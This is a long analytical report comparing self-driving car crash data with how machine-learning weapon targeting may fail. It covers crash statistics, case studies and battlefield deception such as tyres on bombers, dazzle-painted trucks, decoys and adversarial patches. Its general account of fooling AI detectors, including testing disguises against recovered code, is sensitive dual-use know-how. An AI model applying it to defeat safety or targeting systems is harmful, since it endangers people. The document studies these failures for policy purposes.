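# How far self-driving crashes predict AI targeting failures under battlefield deception

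## Why are driving crashes compared with weapon failures, and what does deception change?

Self-driving cars, like weapons that use machine learning to pick out targets, rely on a perception system, which is the sensors and software that turn raw signals into a list of objects and their positions. These cars have driven among the public for years, and in the United States their operators must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Armed forces seldom publish similar reports about their weapons, so researchers who want to know how machine-learning weapons will fail have looked to the cars for evidence.

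The objection to this comparison is that other people on the road have every reason to want an automated car to work. A writer at Mind Matters (2019), a commentary site, observed that, terrorism aside, "no one is trying to game the system and make the car crash". Soldiers, however, hide their vehicles, build dummies and send false signals, and they have the same reasons to deceive a machine as to deceive a human observer. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, counts the adversarial nature of conflict among the reasons autonomous systems may perform worse in the field than in testing. An error rate measured among people who are not trying to cause errors could therefore be a poor guide to the error rate when an enemy is trying to cause them.

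### From an image to an action

A camera sends an image to a computer as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A detector is a trained model that finds objects in this grid and gives each a label and a confidence score. In a common design, a convolutional neural network, layers of small filters pass over the image and respond to local patterns. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as a wheel or a windscreen. Developers train the network on many images in which people have marked the objects, adjusting the filters automatically until the network's output matches the marks.

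Given a new image, the network proposes many candidate boxes of different sizes and positions, each with a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. The software then merges overlapping boxes and drops those that score below a threshold. All later steps depend on the resulting list of objects. The score measures how strongly a box's contents match what the network learned in training, so it can be high even when the label is wrong.

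Engineers can choose which of two errors is more common by moving the threshold, but they can't eliminate both this way. Suppose a box labelled "pedestrian" scores 0.4. With the threshold at 0.5, the software drops the box, and if a person is standing there, the car has no record of them. With the threshold at 0.3, the software keeps the box, and if it contains only a shadow, the car may brake unnecessarily.

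In a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, the engineer Mary Cummings explains that after detecting something, a driverless car has too little time to work through every possibility, so its software acts on a best guess based on probabilities. Military writers call the equivalent chain in a weapon the "detect-to-engage" sequence. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the sequence includes finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition in its last moments.

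| Step | Automated car | Targeting system |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Cameras, often with radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) | Daylight or infrared camera, radar |
| Detect | Box labelled "pedestrian", with a score | Box labelled "tank", with a score |
| Interpret | Estimate where the pedestrian will go next | Track the object and rank it against others |
| Act | Brake, steer or carry on | Alert an operator, fire, or steer towards the object |

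The steps are not always this distinct. Some cars now use a single model that maps sensor data directly to steering and braking, while some weapons only issue an alert and a person carries out the remaining steps.

One of the two kinds of error at the detection step is a missed detection, or false negative, in which the detector does not report an object that is present. In March 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings's 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, reports that the car's sensors had picked up the bus, but the software did not identify the jointed vehicle correctly and filtered out its rear half. The military counterpart would be a drone's detector drawing no box around a tank at the edge of a wood.

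A false detection, or false positive, occurs when a detector reports an object that is absent or misidentifies one that is present. On the road, the familiar result is phantom braking, in which a car stops hard for an obstacle that does not exist and the driver behind runs into it. Cummings gives the hypothetical military example of a drone whose detector labels a truck as a tank with high confidence. She notes that this might not matter on a reconnaissance flight but would matter a great deal if the drone were armed. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a real example from a sales presentation in October 2020. An executive of a military sensor company was demonstrating an algorithm that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles, and in the same video it marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as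 identical targets.

### Cummings's argument

Cummings (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the analogy in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in February. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. She argues that because armed forces are not open about how AI performs on the battlefield, policymakers cannot tell where to set limits or even which problems deserve their attention. Self-driving cars offer a comparison because they use the same family of technology to control a dangerous machine and have produced a great deal of public data.

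Cummings draws on her earlier analysis, with B. Bauchwitz, of the crash reports that companies file with the federal regulator. They sorted San Francisco crashes into four groups by what went wrong: missed detections, possible false detections (half of the crashes), planning mistakes, and unexpected actions by others. In a planning mistake, the car sensed the scene correctly but then did the wrong thing. An example from the last group is a truck that reverses at a junction to make room for its turn and hits the automated car waiting behind it.

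Cummings expects weapons that rely on neural networks to fail in the same ways as self-driving cars because they share the technology. She predicts hallucinations (her word for false detections), poor handling of uncertainty, planning errors and latent failure modes, which are faults that nobody finds until the system is in use. Developers of self-driving cars had anticipated missed detections and poor planning, but she reports that these caused crashes less often than two other kinds of failure, which came to light only once the cars were in real traffic.

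The public record of self-driving crashes is large by military standards, but it is limited. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) draws on 618 reports that California's motor vehicle department had released by January 2024. These reports describe the collision but not what the car's detector had registered a second earlier. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) found no public failure logs from automated cars and used 1,500 dashcam videos from human-driven cars instead. The lack of detector data is presumably why Cummings writes of "possible" false detections.

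The comparison also has a gap on the military side. Cummings says that the vast majority of AI in weapons today follows rules that engineers wrote, and that neural networks are still on their way. Events in 2026 suggest that they have begun to arrive. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukraine uses AI to identify Russian hardware in drone video. On 6 July a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, adds that developers had trained the system to recognise propane tanks, and that the drone missed the tanks and hit a wall. Either the detector or the steering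 could have caused the miss. Outsiders know about it only because Ukrainian investigators had the wreckage, which lends some support to Cummings's complaint about military secrecy.

Cummings concludes that governments should test and certify military AI rigorously. She does not want a ban on AI in weapons, which she considers impractical because the same methods run smart-home devices and plan the routes of commercial aircraft. She also has little faith in human supervision at the moment of attack, because weapons move too fast for it to mean much. She argues that people must exercise judgement earlier, when they decide whether the system is fit for use. She had already called this "meaningful human certification" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine Technology and Society, where she argued that an autonomous weapon should have to be shown to identify targets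 better than people do in similar circumstances. However, her 2025 position paper calls for a moratorium on using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to control any weapon until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate.

### Inputs that someone arranged

Cummings's four groups describe how a crash came about, and none covers deliberate deception. The group for unexpected actions by others comes closest, but the driver of the reversing truck is only trying to get round a corner. The gap is due more to the limits of the data than to an oversight by Cummings. In her 2019 article, she thought it "entirely likely" that someone could exploit the weaknesses of computer vision, and cited attacks on street-sign and face recognition. Her 2025 paper also recalls a case unlike anything in the San Francisco crash reports, the American bombing of a factory in Iraq in 1991. An English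 sign outside identified it as a baby milk plant. The United States called the sign a ruse, and people still dispute what the factory made.

Research on deliberate attacks, by contrast, leaves out accidental failures. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that AI systems also fail through design flaws, with no adversary involved, but place those failures outside their scope. The Geneva centre also treated the two subjects separately, publishing a paper on adversarial attacks (GCSP, 2022) four years before Cummings's paper on cars. A forecast about weapons needs research on both accidental failures and deliberate attacks.

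Inputs to a perception system can be sorted into three kinds. An ordinary input resembles the training data, such as a saloon car ahead in daylight or a tank in the open. A benign unusual input is unlike the training data, but nobody arranged it to cause an error. Examples are the articulated bus and a bus lying on its side. Cummings's 2019 article reproduces a test in which a model had to label a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in odd poses, and she remarks that poses which are rare in everyday driving are typical of a battlefield. Even without enemy deception, war is therefore likely to involve more distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

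A deceptive input is a scene that someone has arranged to make the perception system err. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, similarly describe adversarial attacks as deceptive inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. Popular Science reports a laboratory example in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition model classified the apple as an iPod.

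A deceptive scene differs from an unusual one in what people intended, and a photograph may not show that. A truck could be on its side because a shell knocked it over, or because its crew tipped it to make it look like a wreck. The pixels might be identical, and so would the detector's output. But a crew can try several angles, keep whichever one works and tell other crews about it. Crews may even be able to rehearse. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found the object-recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage unencrypted and still readable. An army that recovers software in that state can test its disguises against it, which other drivers have no reason to do with a self-driving car's software.

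Deception on the battlefield takes several forms, most of them older than machine learning. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, mentions smokescreens against laser-guided munitions and thermal camouflage against infrared cameras. Four terms matter most here:

- Camouflage is colouring, covering or placement that makes an object hard to tell from its surroundings, whether for the eye or for another sensor. It aims at a missed detection.
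- A decoy is an object that someone builds to pass for a real target, such as an inflatable tank. It aims at a false detection.
- Spoofing means sending false signals to a sensor or navigation receiver, so that it registers something absent or computes the wrong position. (Jamming, by contrast, drowns out the real signal and puts nothing in its place.)
- An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, on an object or near it, that an attacker has computed to make a model err. It can aim at either error.

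Adversarial patches are newer than camouflage and decoys, which were made to fool human eyes and may or may not work on a detector. To make a patch, an attacker runs an optimisation against the model, altering the pattern step by step until the model's output is wrong. The result may look to a person like meaningless coloured noise. Patches are one kind of physical adversarial example, a real object or marking whose appearance has been computed to make a model fail. Researchers have tested these examples on road signs, cars and detectors that process aerial images, and have published success rates, which crash reports cannot provide.

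Crash data come from roads where hardly anyone tries to deceive the cars. Do they therefore understate how often machine-learning weapons will fail against an enemy who uses deception? Do experiments with physical adversarial examples supply the missing evidence, or do they measure something else?

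## What kinds of input make automated cars fail?

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) attributes 50% of the crashes in its data to possible false detections, in which the car reacts to something that isn't there. It attributes another 33% to unexpected actions by others, 10% to missed detections and 7% to planning mistakes. If these shares are right, false detections cause five times as many automated car crashes as missed detections.

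The shares come from the 2024 paper that Cummings wrote with Bauchwitz. *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), an article in the American truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that the study covered more than 200 crashes of cars run by Cruise, Waymo and Zoox between December 2021 and November 2023. (Cummings's own chart gives the year as 2023.) With about 200 crashes, chance could move the 50% by some seven percentage points either way, and the 10% by about four. A more serious doubt is whether the analysts put each crash in the right group, because the reports do not include what the detector registered.

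Cummings attributes the largest group of crashes, the possible false detections, to phantom braking. As evidence, she notes that other vehicles hit the automated car from behind in 50% of its crashes, compared with around 30% for human drivers. Possible false detections also make up 50% of the crashes, so the analysts seem to have counted nearly every rear-end collision as one. If so, 50% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

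### Phantom braking and rear-end crashes

Phantom braking certainly happens, but nobody has established its cause. By May 2022, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had received 758 complaints about it from Tesla drivers, according to Cummings's IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. NHTSA also opened an investigation into Zoox, whose cars had braked unexpectedly and caused rear-end collisions, according to Land Line. Cummings cites some evidence that shadows trigger phantom braking and thinks that a low sun washing out the sensors could also contribute.

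Phantom braking is hard to fix because reducing false detections leads to more missed ones, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Carrier Management, an insurance magazine. The radars on cars with automatic braking are poor at telling a road sign from a stopped vehicle, so a car that braked for everything ahead would have constant false alarms.

In early 2024, by contrast, Fords using BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system, hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, found no record of braking by the drivers or the system in either crash, and concluded that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation. The braking record alone doesn't show whether the sensors failed to detect the stationary cars or the software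 disregarded the detections.

The share of rear-end crashes explained by phantom braking is less clear. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an NHTSA presentation, covers 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) Analysts read the companies' reports and recorded what each car was doing before impact. Among driverless cars that another vehicle hit from behind, 78% were stationary, 13% were moving at a low, steady speed and only 9%, or about 23 cars in four years, were slowing down.

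These figures do not rule out detector errors, because a car can brake to a halt for a shadow and be hit after it stops. But many of the stops had ordinary causes, including red lights, stop signs and traffic jams. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of an October 2024 collision in Culver City, in which a car stopped behind the Waymo in a queue rolled forward into its bumper, so no detector error is needed to explain the collision.

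Hard braking does not prove a false detection. Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy, lists a Cruise car that was hit from behind after stopping for a real pedestrian on a crossing. Platform Aeronaut has a similar report of a Waymo in San Francisco that was braking for traffic ahead. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 970 California crash reports and suggests another explanation. An automated car may stop lawfully but earlier or more abruptly than the driver behind expects. In that case, its perception system would be working correctly, and any fault would lie in how the car plans its stops.

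Alam and colleagues used a language model to extract information from the reports. Of 472 crashes involving a stopped automated car, they classed only 23 as stops for an obstruction or because of uncertainty, the category closest to phantom braking. This count is probably too low, because the companies write the reports and have little reason to volunteer that a car stopped for nothing.

Comparing 50% with 30% also doesn't show whether automated cars provoke collisions, because a car that seldom runs into anything will have a high share of rear-end strikes even if other drivers hit it no more often than they hit anyone else. An analyst has to count strikes per mile to find that out. An earlier study, *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021), put the share of rear-end strikes at 73% for automated cars in California.

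Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this for Waymo in *Rise of the machines*, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. The three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
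|---|---|---|
| Crashes serious enough for a police report | 64 | 900,509 |
| Two-vehicle crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind | 13 | 96,452 |
| Share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Rate per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, but they happen 40% less often per mile. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 13 such crashes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Even so, there is no sign in the data that Waymo's braking leads to more rear-end collisions than human braking does. Cruise and Zoox could be different, but they have not published the mileage needed for the same calculation.

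Phantom braking is a real failure that cars and weapons might share, but there is far too little evidence to claim that it causes half of all self-driving crashes.

### Crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers

The IIHS study seems to contradict Land Line's account of the Cummings study on overall safety. According to Land Line, Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 224 for the average human driver and nearly 1,400 for drivers working for services such as Uber. Cruise had as many as 3,000 and Zoox as many as 4,000. Cummings did not consider these comparisons statistically valid, because the automated cars had driven so few miles, and moved on to the causes of the crashes. The IIHS study, by Teoh and colleagues, found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers.

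Most of the difference comes from what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, the federal reporting rule, known as the Standing General Order (SGO), required companies to report almost any physical contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers used each incident's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles, and 64 met that test. Counting only those lowered the rate from 7.4 per million miles, which is close to Land Line's figure, to 1.28. The rate for human drivers was 4.06.

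The IIHS method depends on judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that the descriptions often lack detail. The result also varies by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where most of the cars in Cummings's study drove. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. About half of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside, which helps explain why injuries were rare.

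Waymo's own, newer figures cover about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The second figure is close to the 81% in the IIHS study, which used a different method and older data.

Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, arguing that every company relies on remote staff who interpret scenes for the cars or take control. This is a fair objection to crediting the software alone. The crash rate still describes the service as a whole, but it is a worse guide to a weapon that has to finish its attack without help.

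An analyst also can't infer much from a low crash rate about how often the detector errs. A robotaxi can slow down when the detector's score is low, collect more images and wait. Many crashes also have nothing to do with the detector. Of 45 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-February and mid-August 2025, the Waymo was stationary in 24 and another vehicle hit it from behind in 7 more, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. In one of the 24, a pickup truck came loose from the vehicle towing it and rolled back into a Waymo at a traffic light.

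### Missed objects and unusual scenes

Missed detections are easier to recognise than false ones, because the object is still there afterwards. Cummings mentions Waymos that ran into poles and gates or drove onto flooded roads. Their lidar can't measure the depth of water and has trouble with long, very thin objects. In the NHTSA data, Wiacek classes 10% of crashes as a single vehicle hitting something ahead of it, usually a stationary object. This matches Cummings's 10% for missed detections, but the categories differ, because a car that misjudges a turn may hit a pole it has detected.

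Some such errors come from mundane inputs, such as snow covering part of a lane marking or a branch hiding part of a road sign (Cummings, 2021, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*). People fill in the missing part from experience, but a model that has learned to associate certain edges with a sign may fail when some of those edges are missing. Developers can add pictures of partly hidden signs to the training data, but Cummings doubts that they can do this for every combination of sensor and condition.

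Other scenes are so odd that nobody would think to collect pictures of them. One of Google's early cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) uses this encounter to argue that simulation cannot replace testing on public roads. The scene is a clear example of a benign unusual input, but crash databases contain few like it because they don't record strange scenes that cars handle without crashing.

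The databases mostly contain everyday traffic. Alam and colleagues found ordinary conditions in 89% of the California reports, degraded visibility in about 3%, and an unusual road surface in slightly fewer. They measured weather and road conditions, so a fallen motorcycle on a dry road would still have counted as ordinary. Still, most of the crashes happened in familiar situations such as queues, junctions and lane changes, where anticipating other drivers was at least as hard as seeing them.

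### Perception, prediction and planning in five cases

Cummings's scheme assigns each crash to one group. That works for a car that drives into a pole, but several of the best-known failures belong to more than one group.

In May 2016, Joshua Brown's Tesla was running on Autopilot in Williston, Florida. Autopilot steered within the lane and controlled the speed, while the driver was supposed to supervise. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* recounts that a lorry turned left across the road. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The car hit the trailer and Brown died. Alam and colleagues cite the crash as evidence of limited hazard detection, combined with an inattentive driver who relied too much on the automation. Autopilot failed at perception, so its planning software had no obstacle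 to plan around. The trailer's colour had unintentionally camouflaged it against the sky.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The sensors detected her, but according to *Safety case studies*, an unsigned online collection, the software kept changing her label between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and restarted its forecast of her path each time. This perception error led to a prediction error because the software discarded her earlier movements, which would have shown that she was heading into the car's lane. Uber had also disabled automatic emergency braking and was relying on a safety driver, who was not watching the road.

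A missed detection and an unstable label need different fixes. Better training images might have helped the Tesla, whereas Uber's software could have kept the woman's tracking history and slowed the car without a stable label for her.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cummings reports that the robotaxi had predicted the first collision at least seven seconds before it happened, yet sped up as it approached. It then detected the woman in front of it and braked hard, but still hit her. She ended up under the car, where it had no sensors, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb.

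The detector worked at the start, and the car forecast danger but did not act on it, so the early failure was in planning. FreightWaves' summary of research at Carnegie Mellon attributes this to programming that could not recognise a pedestrian about to be struck in the next lane. Perception failed only after the impact, when the software lost track of her. Pulling over was another planning error, since the car's accelerometers had just registered a collision. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned, which run to almost 200 pages. Few other crashes are so well documented, and these steps would have been hard to separate using only a short crash report. Cummings classifies the crash under unexpected actions by others, which fits its beginning better than its end.

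**School buses, December 2025.** Waymo recalled its whole fleet's software because its cars kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Nobody was hurt. Cummings lists this as a planning mistake, which is plausible because a bus is hard to miss. However, the cars may have detected the buses but missed their flashing lights or folding stop signs, and her paper gives no evidence to rule that out.

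In January 2026, an empty Waymo in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone at about 8.30 in the morning. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the investigation's preliminary findings.

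The car's own sensors could not have detected a child hidden behind an SUV, so the main issue is whether the car should have been going more slowly. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling such a crash unavoidable is unconvincing if a careful driver would have reacted to the surroundings. On that view, the car's prediction and planning were at fault, because the visible clues all suggested that a child might appear.

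Perception was clearly the main technical failure in only one of these five cases, the Florida crash. This is partly because journalists and investigators choose cases that raise difficult issues, so the five cases can't show how common perception failures are overall. But the low count does limit what a better detector could have prevented in these cases, and it makes the car record less useful for forecasting the errors of a detector in a weapon.

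### How hostile is the road?

In the summer of 2023, activists protesting against robotaxi companies' use of San Francisco's streets discovered that a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet would immobilise the car until someone removed the cone. They were exploiting the car's cautious response to a real obstruction, rather than causing a false detection in the usual sense. Researchers have since staged similar tricks, and UC Irvine (2022) had already warned that a box, bicycle or cone beside the road could bring a driverless car to a dangerous stop.

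Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that cut in front of a Waymo, reversed into it when it stopped, then pulled forward and reversed into it again. The driver seems to have hit the Waymo on purpose, but this was a physical attack that didn't require fooling the car's sensors.

Crash data don't reliably show how common such behaviour is, because immobilising a robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet would not normally produce a crash report. California has also collected reports of disengagements, the occasions when a test car's automation switches off or a person takes over. However, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) notes that the state gave companies no standard list of causes, and that the amount of detail in the reports varied substantially between companies.

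California's form for actual collisions, as Alam and colleagues describe it, has spaces for the vehicles, damage and injuries, and boxes for weather, lighting, road surface, movement before the collision and type of collision. None of the fields they name is for intent. The federal database is larger, with 137 data elements per record according to *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025), and it includes a written account of the crash. Understanding AI learned of the SUV from such an account. But Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all these accounts, and some entirely.

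Even a complete account of a crash would reveal little about how the car's software interpreted the scene. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* could not reconstruct the steps from perception to action because outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms. About three-quarters of the California reports omitted even the automated car's speed.

Deliberate deception on the road is probably rare, given that Alam and colleagues could place most collisions in a few familiar traffic situations. But this can't be confirmed from the databases. If someone altered a stop sign and a robotaxi drove through it into another car, the form would list a collision at a junction, and would mention the alteration only if the company's staff had noticed it and written it down.

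## How do armed forces deceive targeting systems, and does it work on machine vision?

Crash databases rarely record whether anybody meant to fool a car. In the war in Ukraine, both armies use deception constantly and publicise the tricks they catch the other side using, but outsiders seldom learn whether a trick worked. The better-documented successes fooled people, such as pilots and drone operators. There is much less evidence that battlefield deception has fooled a trained detector, and most of it is photographs and expert opinion.

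Soldiers can hide a target, build an imitation of one, or corrupt a signal that a weapon relies on. The best evidence that any of these works would be a count of how often it succeeded. An official statement is weaker evidence, because the speaker may know the facts but have reasons to slant them. Experts can explain why a trick should work without having tested it. A photograph usually shows only that someone tried to deceive the enemy.

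### Hiding a target

In August 2023, a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber with tyres laid across its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* favours the explanation that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that find their targets by comparing images. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which use infrared cameras to look for the target near the end of their flight. Some observers thought the tyres were crude armour against drones.

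A seeker of this kind carries stored images of its targets. In a simple design, the software compares a stored image with each part of the live picture and scores how well the pixels match. A common score is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated pictures. The missile steers towards the best match if its score exceeds a threshold. Rubber warms and cools at a different rate from metal, so tyres laid on a wing could break up its outline in infrared and lower the score. Radio jamming has no effect on a seeker that only receives light or heat, so the defender has a reason to change the aircraft's appearance.

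The only official support for this explanation is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. In September 2024 she told a panel on AI that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* had called their effectiveness unknown, and the outlet later reported Moore's remark as confirmation by the US military. But Moore gave no figures and named no model or test. She was also talking about computer vision models in general, and a missile's matching software may not fail in the same way.

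Around the end of May 2026, pictures of Russian trucks with bold white stripes began circulating on social media. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's weapons included the Hornet, a polystyrene attack drone made in the United States for a reported $6,000 each.

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares the stripes with the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy adopted in 1917. Dazzle paint made a ship's range and course harder for a submarine crew to judge through a periscope, but it did not hide the ship. The trucks' stripes, which extend over the wheels and tyres, are also far more conspicuous to a person than plain green, so if they hide a truck at all, they hide it only from software.

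Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint takes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model learned from. The enemy causes this distribution shift deliberately. A model trained on Russian vehicles may rely on cues such as forest green and the "Z" invasion symbol. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, expected stripes to affect the detector if its training images contained none.

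Both men gave expert opinions, and neither cited a trial. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) states that experts confirm the effect, but the only expert it names is Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, and it repeats what he told RFE/RL.

Humphreys also expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine could retrain its model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint. RFE/RL suggested that this cycle might already have begun, because a truck with a swirling design had appeared after the zebra stripes. But Newdick's article of 1 June included both designs, in pictures that had surfaced within days of each other. Two units painting their vehicles differently would explain the two designs equally well.

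Newdick points out ways the paint could fail. An infrared camera might barely detect it, especially at longer wavelengths. Ukraine could also train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them.

A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative behind many of the country's battlefield innovations, told RFE/RL that Russia was "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics. The statement suggests that Ukraine takes the camouflage seriously. It does not establish that stripes ever caused a missed detection, and Brave1 would have had little reason to publicize one.

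The spokesperson added that a human always authorises a strike. In the Hornet's reported "choose-and-forget" sequence, an operator selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone flies into it. The stripes could help the truck while software is searching the road and deciding what to flag to the operator. They are less likely to help once the operator has chosen the truck, because the drone then only has to follow an object the operator has already identified.

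### Imitating a target

The fullest public attempt to count hits on decoys followed NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes how Yugoslav forces in Kosovo set out fake artillery pieces made of logs on old lorry wheels and a fake bridge made of plastic sheeting. The two sides disagreed widely about how much real equipment NATO had hit, and *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) gives the rival counts.

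| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence leaders, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Part of the gap is due to different ways of counting. NATO's review accepted a strike if a second source, such as cockpit video or a satellite image, supported the pilot's report. Newsweek relied on a draft report by investigators who had looked for wrecks on the ground. They arrived in July, after the Yugoslav army had time to remove damaged vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* also explains that 12 of the 26 destroyed "tanks" the investigators found were self-propelled guns. Rebecca Grant, who defended NATO's figures in *True Blue*, had been a consultant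 to the US Air Force on the campaign.

NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, according to The Independent. It validated 93, attributed 19 to duplicate reports, found that 9 had hit decoys and could not confirm the other 60. Without the duplicates, decoys account for at least 9 of 162 strikes, or 6%. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 43%. This range assumes that NATO was right about the 93 strikes it validated.

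These decoys deceived people. Phil Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, recalls in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that he searched for vehicles with binoculars from above 10,000 feet, where decoys were hard to tell from real ones. Pilots often didn't try to tell them apart. They bombed whatever they found, and if it disappeared they concluded that it had probably been a decoy. Haun defends this practice, arguing that bombs were plentiful and targets were scarce. The equivalent in a detector would be a low threshold, which produces more false detections but misses fewer targets. A strike on a decoy can therefore result from a deliberate choice as well as from a failure to recognise the decoy.

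One of Haun's mistakes did not involve a decoy. In May 1999 he followed tank tracks to a barn and bombed it. The barn held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. When he visited the farm in 2010, the family told him that the tanks had been there but had left the day before the attack.

Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable decoys of aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and other equipment, mostly from China, according to *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026), which cites the trade-data service Import Genius. Brüggmann says the decoys can imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and fool radar. The customs data indicate how much Russia spent, but not how many Ukrainian drones the decoys attracted.

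Russia has also used cheaper imitations, such as outlines of bombers painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of mannequins in military gear at roadside positions in occupied Ukraine, posed as the mobile teams that shoot down drones. The channel's analysts thought the mannequins were likely meant to counter drones that find and attack targets automatically, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). The footage is good evidence that the mannequins exist, but the analysts inferred their purpose. Ukrainian drone operators had been attacking such teams since at least May, so Russia would have had reason to use mannequins even if Ukraine had no AI.

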